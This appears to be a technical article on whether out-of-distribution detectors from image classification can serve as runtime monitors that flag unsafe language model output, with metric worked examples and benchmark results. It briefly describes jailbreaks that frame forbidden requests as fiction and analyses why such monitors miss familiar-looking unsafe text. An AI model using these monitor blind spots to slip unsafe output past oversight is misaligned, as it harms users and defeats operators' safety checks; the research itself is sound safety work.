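# Do Out-of-Distribution Detectors Built for Image Classifiers Detect Unsafe Language Model Output?

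## Out-of-distribution detection and language models: the background

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a deployed machine learning model receives an input from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers. For example, if a classifier trained on photographs of animals receives a photograph of a car, an OOD detector should flag the image so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person.

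Language models may write text that causes or assists harm, or that deceives its reader. An unsafe generation is text that does any of these things under a stated policy. Developers would like to catch such text without first collecting examples of every possible harm, and OOD detectors look attractive because many of them need only normal examples. Whether these detectors can catch unsafe generations depends on how they work and on how closely a language model resembles the classifiers they were designed for.

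### From image to label

An image classifier is usually a neural network. Its early and middle layers turn the pixels into features, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe the image in ways that help tell the classes apart. The final layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier labels the image with the most probable class.

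If a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, receives a photograph that produces logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The network has no output for "neither", so the two probabilities must add up to 1 even for a photograph of an airplane. If the airplane produces logits of 1 and −2, both well below the cat's, softmax again returns about 95% and 5%, because only the difference between the logits matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example of an airplane, which can receive a confident label if it has the features that separate cats from dogs. Training did not reward the network for learning what separates airplanes from both.

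### What counts as out-of-distribution

The field worked for years without a formal definition of OOD, until *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed one. The paper presents a benchmark that runs about 40 methods under one protocol. It defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε above 0, some region holds more than a share δ of the first distribution's probability and less than a share ε of the reference distribution's. This means that the two hardly overlap. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a collection of labelled animal pictures because the pair "this image, car" has no probability there. The definition is strict enough to exclude a distribution if a tenth of its data could equally well have come from the reference distribution. In practice nobody has the reference distribution itself, so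 detectors rely on a reference set of examples that they treat as familiar.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of data shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the existing labels still apply, as with a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the classifier was not trained to recognize. Work on images mostly aims to detect semantic shift, and Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it a dog.

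OOD data also vary in how far they are from the ID data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the near-OOD sets in the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark to differ from the ID data only in meaning, while the far-OOD sets also differ clearly in style. Near-OOD images are hard to detect because a network may never have learned the features that distinguish them from ID images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector that measures distance between features did barely better than chance.

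A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Here, a higher score always means a less familiar input. The operator sets the threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms. The scores that matter most for language models come from the softmax probabilities (maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and its refinement ODIN), the logits (the energy score) or the features (feature-density detectors). All of them can work on a trained network without retraining it.

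### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector scores ten images sent to the cat-and-dog classifier. The scores are invented.

| Image | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | OOD | 0.95 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.90 |
| Blurred dog | ID | 0.80 |
| Horse | OOD | 0.75 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.60 |
| Cat in shadow | ID | 0.50 |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.35 |
| Dog on a lawn | ID | 0.30 |
| Cat on a sofa | ID | 0.20 |
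| Cat, close up | ID | 0.10 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD example scores higher than a random ID one. For example, five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs. If an airplane and a teapot each outscore all five ID images, a horse and a fox each outscore four, and a wolf outscores three, then the OOD image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD examples tend to score lower than ID ones.

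AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of ID examples wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD examples. With five OOD images, catching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold depends only on the lowest-scoring one, the wolf at 0.35. At that threshold, the detector also flags the blurred dog and the cat in shadow, so FPR@95 is 40%.

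Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures the share of OOD images a detector catches once the operator has chosen what rate of false alarms to accept. If the operator accepts a false alarm on one ID image in five, the threshold can be 0.60, and the detector catches four of the five OOD images, a recall of 80%. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the detector catches only the airplane and the teapot, and recall falls to 40%. This is often the most informative of the three metrics for a system that handles a large volume of ordinary traffic.

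Published figures need to be read with care because papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD examples as the positives, as the definitions above do. Yang and colleagues had earlier treated ID examples as the positives, and several newer image benchmarks do too. Under that convention, FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images. In the table, that means accepting all five ID images, so the horse, the fox and the wolf are also accepted and the figure is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same either way. Below, "miss rate" means this reversed version of FPR@95.

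### How well detection works on images

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on several collections, including CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet-1K (photographs in a thousand classes). The table gives AUROC for six detectors on standard convolutional networks. Of the two not yet introduced, nearest neighbours measures the distance to the closest training examples in feature space, and ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing an energy-style score.

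| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy score | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method performed best on every benchmark. Among the methods that need no retraining, ASH ranked first on ImageNet-1K but below most of the others on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD images were consistently harder to detect than far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The thousand classes were too varied to sort the sets by meaning. Most detectors also reacted to changes in appearance that they should have ignored, which matters for any system in real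 use. When the researchers added blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the ID data, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten percentage points.

Those results date from 2023, and stronger networks have since improved detection in the easy cases. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00 on pairs of image datasets, using a Mahalanobis distance on the features of DINOv3, a large network pretrained without labels.

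Detectors perform worse on harder test sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for labelling errors and kept 655 photographs of things that belong to none of the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". These photographs were collected in the same way as the ID images, so there are few differences in style for a detector to use. The team ran 21 detectors on a strong classifier and reported the best detector's result for each test set, which makes every figure optimistic. The miss rate was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 16.9% on NINCO, an established near-OOD set. On the new images it was 65%, with an AUROC of 0.84.

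They also tried models that match images against written class names, adding names for things outside the thousand classes. With names of lookalikes generated by a language model, the best miss rate was about 51%. With the correct names of the OOD objects, it dropped to 6%. The features evidently held enough information to separate the images, but the detectors lacked the right alternative names. This is a problem for OOD detection because its appeal is that nobody has to know the alternatives in advance.

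In industrial settings too, a detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many OOD objects. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million objects, mostly foods, in a prototype sorting machine and tested 22 detectors. The best, GRAM, compares activation statistics across many layers and reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on near-OOD objects. Its miss rate on these objects was 36% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of good items and 55% when it was set to accept 99%. On one task, where the known classes were almond products, GRAM let through 57.6% of cigarette butts at the looser setting. Images less similar to the known classes were not always easier to detect. The energy score averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on near-OOD foods but 0.69 on unrelated pictures such as landscapes and textures.

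A detector's performance depends on how the network was trained as well as on the test set. In a companion study, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training dataset and differed only in training recipe. The type of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and recipe accounted for another 21%, more than either did alone. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another, even when both networks sort the same photographs into the same classes.

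Developers can try to improve a detector by fitting it on sample OOD data, but much of the apparent gain may be an artefact. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested fitted detectors first on OOD images from a dataset sampled during fitting, then on images from a dataset not used in fitting. A linear detector fitted on the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers had an AUROC of 0.95 in the first test and 0.75 in the second, while a score that needed no fitting reached 0.81. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. On ImageNet-1K, fitting produced some real gain, raising AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on unseen datasets, but the first test, which is the usual one, would have reported 0.99. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did not cause this problem.

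### Text as a series of classifications

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. Given the text so far, the network computes features, then one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. After "The quick brown fox", a well-trained model should give "jumps" a high probability. The system picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability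 of 0.01.

Each step is thus a classification in which the vocabulary is the set of classes, with features, logits and probabilities in the same places as in an image classifier. This is why one can compute the image detectors' scores on a language model. However, unlike the class "cat", which describes what an image shows, a token is only the next piece of a text, and several tokens may be equally good.

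Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through instruction tuning and training from human feedback. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses, usually with the same next-token objective. In training from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as typically a language model with a different output layer. Developers use both methods to teach a model to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones.

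A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round that training, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. To protect against jailbreaks and other failures, developers can add a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations to judge prompts or responses. "Runtime monitor" is a broader term for a component that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of a model in use and triggers an action, such as blocking a response or alerting a person, when the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from a guard model, which has learned from examples of harm, or from an OOD detector, which may use only its reference set.

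## Unfamiliar, mistaken and unsafe: three properties and the argument that links them

An OOD detector measures, at best, how unfamiliar an example is. Someone running an image classifier usually wants to know whether its label is wrong, and someone running a language model may want to know whether its response could cause harm. An example can have any one of these properties without the others, so the case for using image detectors on language models depends on how often the three occur together.

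### Definitions

An example is unfamiliar if it is OOD relative to the reference data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the usual definition of OOD as a difference in distribution, where the relevant distribution depends on the application. It also defines OOD examples as those a model cannot or should not generalise to, which mixes familiarity with ability. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the first definition and distinguish four kinds of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

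The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is hard to draw even in simple cases. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%, but no step clearly moved the pictures out of distribution.

An example is mistaken if the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues write f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one, and define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which the two agree:

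D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The scope is specific to one trained network, so retraining on the same data may bring some inputs into scope and push others out, even though none of them has become more or less familiar.

A model can give correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a formula learned from a small region of a repeating function gave essentially exact answers for 56% of the test points farther out. A detector based on distance to the nearest training point rejected all of them. A model can also be mistaken on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that a network fails to learn because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

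Whether a response is unsafe depends on the stated policy, not on its accuracy. A response that gives the wrong date for a battle is mistaken but usually harmless, while working instructions for stealing a car are unsafe even though they are accurate.

### Four cases

Suppose an assistant answers everyday questions and drafts letters, and its reference set consists of ordinary English responses. The table shows how a perfect OOD detector, which flags all unfamiliar text and nothing else, would classify four responses.

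| Case | Example | Perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | Steps for boiling an egg | Passes it, correctly |
| Familiar and unsafe | A polite notice in a bank's usual style that asks the customer to reply with a password | Passes it, a miss |
| Unfamiliar and safe | Steps for boiling an egg, in Latin verse | Flags it, a false alarm |
| Unfamiliar and unsafe | Advice on getting into a neighbour's house, in a home-made cipher | Flags it, correctly |

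How much the misses and false alarms matter depends on how common each case is. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and 60 of the unsafe responses and 5% of the safe ones are unfamiliar. The perfect detector flags 60 + 495 = 555 responses. It catches 60% of the unsafe responses, but only 11% of its alarms concern unsafe text. Better OOD detection cannot improve these figures, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar responses without error.

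A real detector does worse. Let u be the share of unsafe responses that are unfamiliar, r the share of unfamiliar text that the detector flags, and a the share of familiar text that it flags. If it treats safe and unsafe text alike within each group, its recall on unsafe text is

u·r + (1 − u)·a

With u = 0.6, r = 0.8 and a = 0.05, recall is 50%.

### The argument for transfer

The argument that image detectors can flag unsafe text has five premises.

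1. The score rises with unfamiliarity: for a single prediction, a less familiar input gets a higher score.
2. A score for one prediction extends to a whole text.
3. Developers can specify a suitable reference distribution and sample from it.
4. Unsafe generations are unfamiliar relative to that distribution, and more so than safe ones.
5. A threshold set on reference data holds in use.

If all five are true, an unsafe response is unfamiliar, its individual predictions score high, and the score for the whole text is therefore high enough to cross the threshold, while the scores of most safe responses stay below it. The conclusion fails if any one of the five is false.

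If the score does not rise with unfamiliarity, the detector gives no useful signal. This happened in Li and colleagues' test with dogs, where the classifier was 95% accurate on its own classes but the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A detector may combine sound scores for single predictions in the wrong way. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports a test with paragraph-long film reviews as ID data and reviews of one or two sentences as OOD data. Scoring each review by the sum of its words' log-probabilities gave an AUROC close to 0. Every extra word lowers the sum, so the long, familiar reviews scored lower than the short, unfamiliar ones. Perplexity, which averages over the words, cut FPR@95 from nearly 100% to 17%.

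The reference distribution determines what an OOD score means. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could rate any dog as a hundred times more OOD than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect animals that are neither. They conclude that the user decides what counts as OOD. The developer of an assistant also has to choose a reference set. Logs of past traffic will probably contain some harmful responses, which then count as familiar, while a small hand-picked set will leave out many legitimate requests.

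The argument also requires unsafe text to be unfamiliar, but the bank notice in the table is unsafe and familiar. Whether safe text is typical is an empirical question that can't be settled from the first three premises.

Finally, a detector may rank responses perfectly and still have its threshold in the wrong place. One way to set the threshold is to compare each new score with the scores of held-out reference examples. If 3 of 99 held-out examples score at least as high as a new response, its conformal p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. An operator who flags every response with a p-value of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of safe responses on average, as long as these come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out that the studies behind this bound consider classifiers,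 where one feature describes the whole input and all inputs come from a single ID distribution. An assistant's users change their topics and languages from month to month, so its safe responses may stop matching the held-out examples. The bound also covers only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any unsafe responses.

### How many mistakes a perfect OOD detector misses

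Guérin and colleagues did the perfect-detector calculation on real image classifiers, with mistakes in place of unsafe text. They argue that people adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for detecting mistakes because they believed a network correctly classifies inputs like its training data. The same detector can be used to flag either OOD inputs or mistakes, and only the evaluation differs.

They used three image collections as ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD datasets, making 27 pairs. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause a mistake. They used two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, with each pair, for a total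 of 54 scenarios.

The team knew which images were OOD, so they simulated a detector that flags exactly those and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. With new classes, median recall was below 0.93, so in most scenarios this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes. All the missed mistakes were on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision was always 1 for new classes because the classifier has no correct label to give them. It was considerably lower for the other two types because the classifier still labelled many of those images correctly.

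The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test, and it could easily be higher in use. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 familiar images wrong, which is 500 mistakes. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier gets wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 mistakes, or 95%. If the test adds only 500 such images, the detector catches 500 of 1,000 mistakes, or half.

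Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Four used the logits: MSP, the energy score, and a version of each with ReAct, which first clips the highest values in the last layer. The other two used features: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. Pairwise statistical tests across the 54 scenarios ranked the monitors differently for detecting mistakes than for detecting OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on mistakes but not on OOD images, and ReAct helped most clearly on mistakes. A developer who picks a monitor by its OOD results may therefore miss the one that is best at detecting mistakes.

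These comparisons don't settle how to set a threshold. Five of the six monitors need one, and the team used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled failures, which an operator with only a reference set doesn't have.

In a smaller experiment, the team removed from the reference set the training images that the network had misclassified. Outside-the-Box's average recall on mistakes rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but it makes sense to remove unsafe responses from a text detector's reference set too. The detector treats everything in that set as normal, so unsafe responses left there make similar ones look familiar.

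### What the scores measure instead

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect OOD detector. Li and colleagues argue that the scores of an ordinary classifier cannot provide one because they measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution.

Scores computed from the logits, such as MSP and the energy score, reflect label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label fits. OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input comes from the reference distribution at all. Label uncertainty can be high even for familiar images. For example, some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several correct labels, and logit-based scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it had on real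 trucks. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested BART, a language model that its developers had trained as a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four logit-based scores had miss rates of 95% to 96% on sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% on material adapted from a question-answering dataset. The caption result is less damaging than it looks because the three labels still apply to captions, so the classifier may have been both confident and right. If so, its confidence was a good sign that its answers were correct, even though it was a poor sign of whether the captions were unfamiliar.

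Detectors that use features have two further problems. One is that the features may lack the necessary information, as with the dogs. Li and colleagues measured this by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features, and testing it on held-out images. An ordinary detector isn't trained on OOD examples, so the oracle's error is a rough lower limit on the detector's error. On a difficult near-OOD set for ImageNet, the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images.

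The other problem is that most feature directions are irrelevant to the task, yet the Mahalanobis distance counts them all. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and kept the number of components that gave the best detection. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but they needed the OOD images to choose that number. The 32 components that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others.

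Language models estimate the probability of text, but using that probability as the score doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. The ID data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, the OOD data come from one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data rates a number as less familiar the farther it is from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 rates larger numbers as less familiar, and it detects OOD data better, with an AUROC of 0.92. Optimal detection depends on how probable an example is under the OOD distribution compared with the ID distribution, and a model of the ID data estimates only the ID probability.

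Showing the classifier some OOD examples helps it detect later ones that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "other" class. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### The case for an imperfect proxy

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a proxy only has to be useful. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which proposed MSP as a detector, treated detecting misclassified examples and detecting OOD examples as related problems. It found that both kinds of examples tend to have lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ones.

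Medical data provide good evidence for this reply. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered recordings of brain activity by, for example, shuffling the channels or changing the sampling rate. MSP, ODIN, the energy score and ASH largely failed to detect the changes, while detectors based on a generative model did considerably better. Yet both groups of scores predicted a classifier's errors in recognising abnormal recordings and in telling healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

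*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on materials science networks that predict physical properties. The best detector had an average AUROC of only 0.531. Still, withholding the predictions with the highest detector scores removed large errors more often than withholding predictions at random. Depending on the detector, it closed 14% to 37% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

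Developers can also use separate scores for unfamiliar inputs and mistaken predictions. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if it passes both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold, and report that this makes classifiers more reliable than using a single score. Adding the OOD score clearly helped with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones. Relying on the OOD score alone is riskier, because methods tuned for OOD detection did relatively poorly at detecting failures in several studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026).

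OOD detection is sometimes hardly better than random rejection as a proxy for detecting mistakes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, monitored a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The network made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. An OOD monitor that checked brightness and three other image properties rejected 19.1% of the images. The network had made mistakes on 21% of those, about what random rejection would give. A monitor of the network's internal values rejected 10.6% of the images, and the network had made mistakes on 38% of those. Together, these two monitors and a check on the aircraft's position caught about half of the mistakes, but they also rejected 31% of all images needlessly. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the OOD monitor rejected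 all of them, including every image on which the network made a mistake.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also offers a theoretical reply, deriving error bounds for far-OOD detection that hold if the data are not too concentrated in any small region. Such results might cover the message in cipher, which is far from ordinary English, but they help little with the bank notice.

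The defence is also weaker for harm than for mistakes. Label uncertainty should predict mistakes because, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, a label with a probability of 55% is wrong 45% of the time. Uncertainty has no such link to harm, since a model can write a fraudulent letter while assigning high probability to every word.

### What counts as an error in open-ended text

Out-of-model-scope detection looks like a better goal, but its definition requires a correct answer for every input. Even in runway detection, researchers have to choose what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues divide the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and accept a prediction if the result is at least 0.7. Most applications use 0.5, so they would accept a box that scores 0.6. Dario and colleagues also count a whole image as a mistake if it contains one missed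 runway or one spurious box. Someone judging a long response similarly has to decide whether a single false sentence makes the whole response wrong.

A request for a wedding toast has no single correct answer Ω(x). One could instead define an error as any response outside a set of acceptable ones, but people would choose that set differently depending on what they care about. If a user asks for a three-sentence summary, a four-sentence one can be accurate but fails to follow the instruction. If a user asks for a scam letter, a convincing one follows the instruction but violates the safety policy, and a refusal complies with the policy but not the instruction.

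The number of acceptable answers also affects the scores. A toast can begin in dozens of ways, so even the most likely first word may have a low probability when nothing is wrong. The same problem arose with Li and colleagues' photographs that had several correct labels, and in text it can arise at almost every word.

Because a language model's output is sampled, the model may give a safe response to a prompt on one run and an unsafe response on the next. The prompt alone therefore cannot be classed as inside or outside the model's scope. The prompt and response have to be judged together, and for unsafe generations the standard is the developer's policy. If one developer forbids all advice about medicines and another forbids only wrong doses, the same detector run on the same responses can have a different AUROC under each policy.

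## Softmax confidence and ODIN

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest of the image detectors, uses the probability of a classifier's top label as a measure of confidence, and low confidence as a sign of OOD input. ODIN uses the same probability but first adjusts the logits and the image. Both depend on the first premise of the argument for transfer, that a single prediction gets a higher OOD score when its input is less familiar. The evidence for this premise is fairly good for images that differ clearly from the training data, but much weaker for text.

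### Maximum softmax probability

If f_k(x) is the logit of class k for an input x, then

MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

and the OOD score is 1 − MSP(x). When a photograph gives the cat-and-dog classifier logits of 4 and 1, the MSP is 0.95 and the score is 0.05. The detector needs no OOD examples and no computation beyond what the classifier already does.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports AUROCs for several pairs of image datasets. A CIFAR-10 classifier's MSP had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating its test images from photographs of scenes and 0.97 for separating them from random noise. For CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.88. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they were 0.85 on printed characters and 0.90 on noise. MSP also separated the three classifiers' correct answers from their mistakes, with AUROCs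 between 0.87 and 0.97.

The rankings were good even though the probabilities were misleading. The digit classifier's average confidence was 91% on random noise and 86% on digits it got wrong. Softmax uses exponentials, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. MSP works because confidence on familiar images is usually even higher. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using reference data and can't read a confidence of 91% as a 9% risk of error.

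The same paper includes early tests on text. A sentiment classifier for film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. Classifiers of news stories detected unseen subjects with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95, but a classifier of newsgroup posts reached only 0.75. The test most like next-token prediction used a part-of-speech tagger, which makes a prediction for every word. The tagger was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and its MSP detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80 and words from weblogs with 0.61. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. They were unusually close in style to newspaper prose, and much unsafe text is also close in style to ordinary text.

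Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

### ODIN step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* to widen the gap in confidence between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

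The first step is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before softmax:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. The top class always stays the same, but changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Chen, Xia and colleagues give an example with three classes in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025). The last column extends their example to a temperature that ODIN often uses.

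| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.731 | 0.62 | 0.3344 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 0.58 | 0.3338 |

At a temperature of 1, the first input has the lower confidence because its second logit is so close to its top one. Its third logit is far behind, but that hardly raises the confidence, since a class with a probability of only about 0.0001 has little left to lose. At a temperature of 2, classes with logits far below the top one get a larger share of the probability. The second input's other two logits are each only two points below its top one, and together those classes get more probability than the first input's other two. The second input therefore has the lower confidence at temperatures above about 1.45.

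Such a reversal cannot happen with the cat-and-dog classifier, because with two classes the top probability at a given temperature depends only on the difference between the two logits. The input with the larger difference gets the higher confidence at every temperature.

Liang and colleagues explain why a high temperature helps. When T is large, the top probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others,

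U₁ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠ŷ} (f_ŷ(x) − f_i(x))

where N is the number of classes and ŷ is the top class. In the example, U₁ is 5 for the first input and 2 for the second. At lower temperatures the average squared gap, U₂, also matters, and a larger U₂ lowers the confidence. This hurts detection because ID images tend to have a larger U₂ than OOD images with the same U₁. A photograph of a dog, for instance, gives "cat" a logit close to that of "dog" but leaves "truck" far behind. Raising the temperature removes the penalty for this normal pattern. In the experiments, the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

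The second step makes a small change to the image. ODIN computes the gradient of the log of the top probability with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's confidence. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T))

The log of the confidence rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. ID images tend to have larger gradients, so their confidence rises more. In a hypothetical example, two images both start with a confidence of 0.80, ε is 0.001, and the absolute gradients sum to 100 for the ID image and 40 for the OOD image. Their confidence rises to about 0.88 and 0.83, so a threshold can separate them. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

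In the third step, ODIN runs the changed image through the network and flags it if S_ŷ(x̃; T) is at or below a threshold. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ODIN takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while MSP takes one forward pass.

### How much ODIN gained

The table shows some of Liang and colleagues' results for two network architectures. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The miss rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

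| Network and ID data | OOD data | Miss rate, MSP | Miss rate, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 0.830 | 0.971 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 0.766 | 0.778 |

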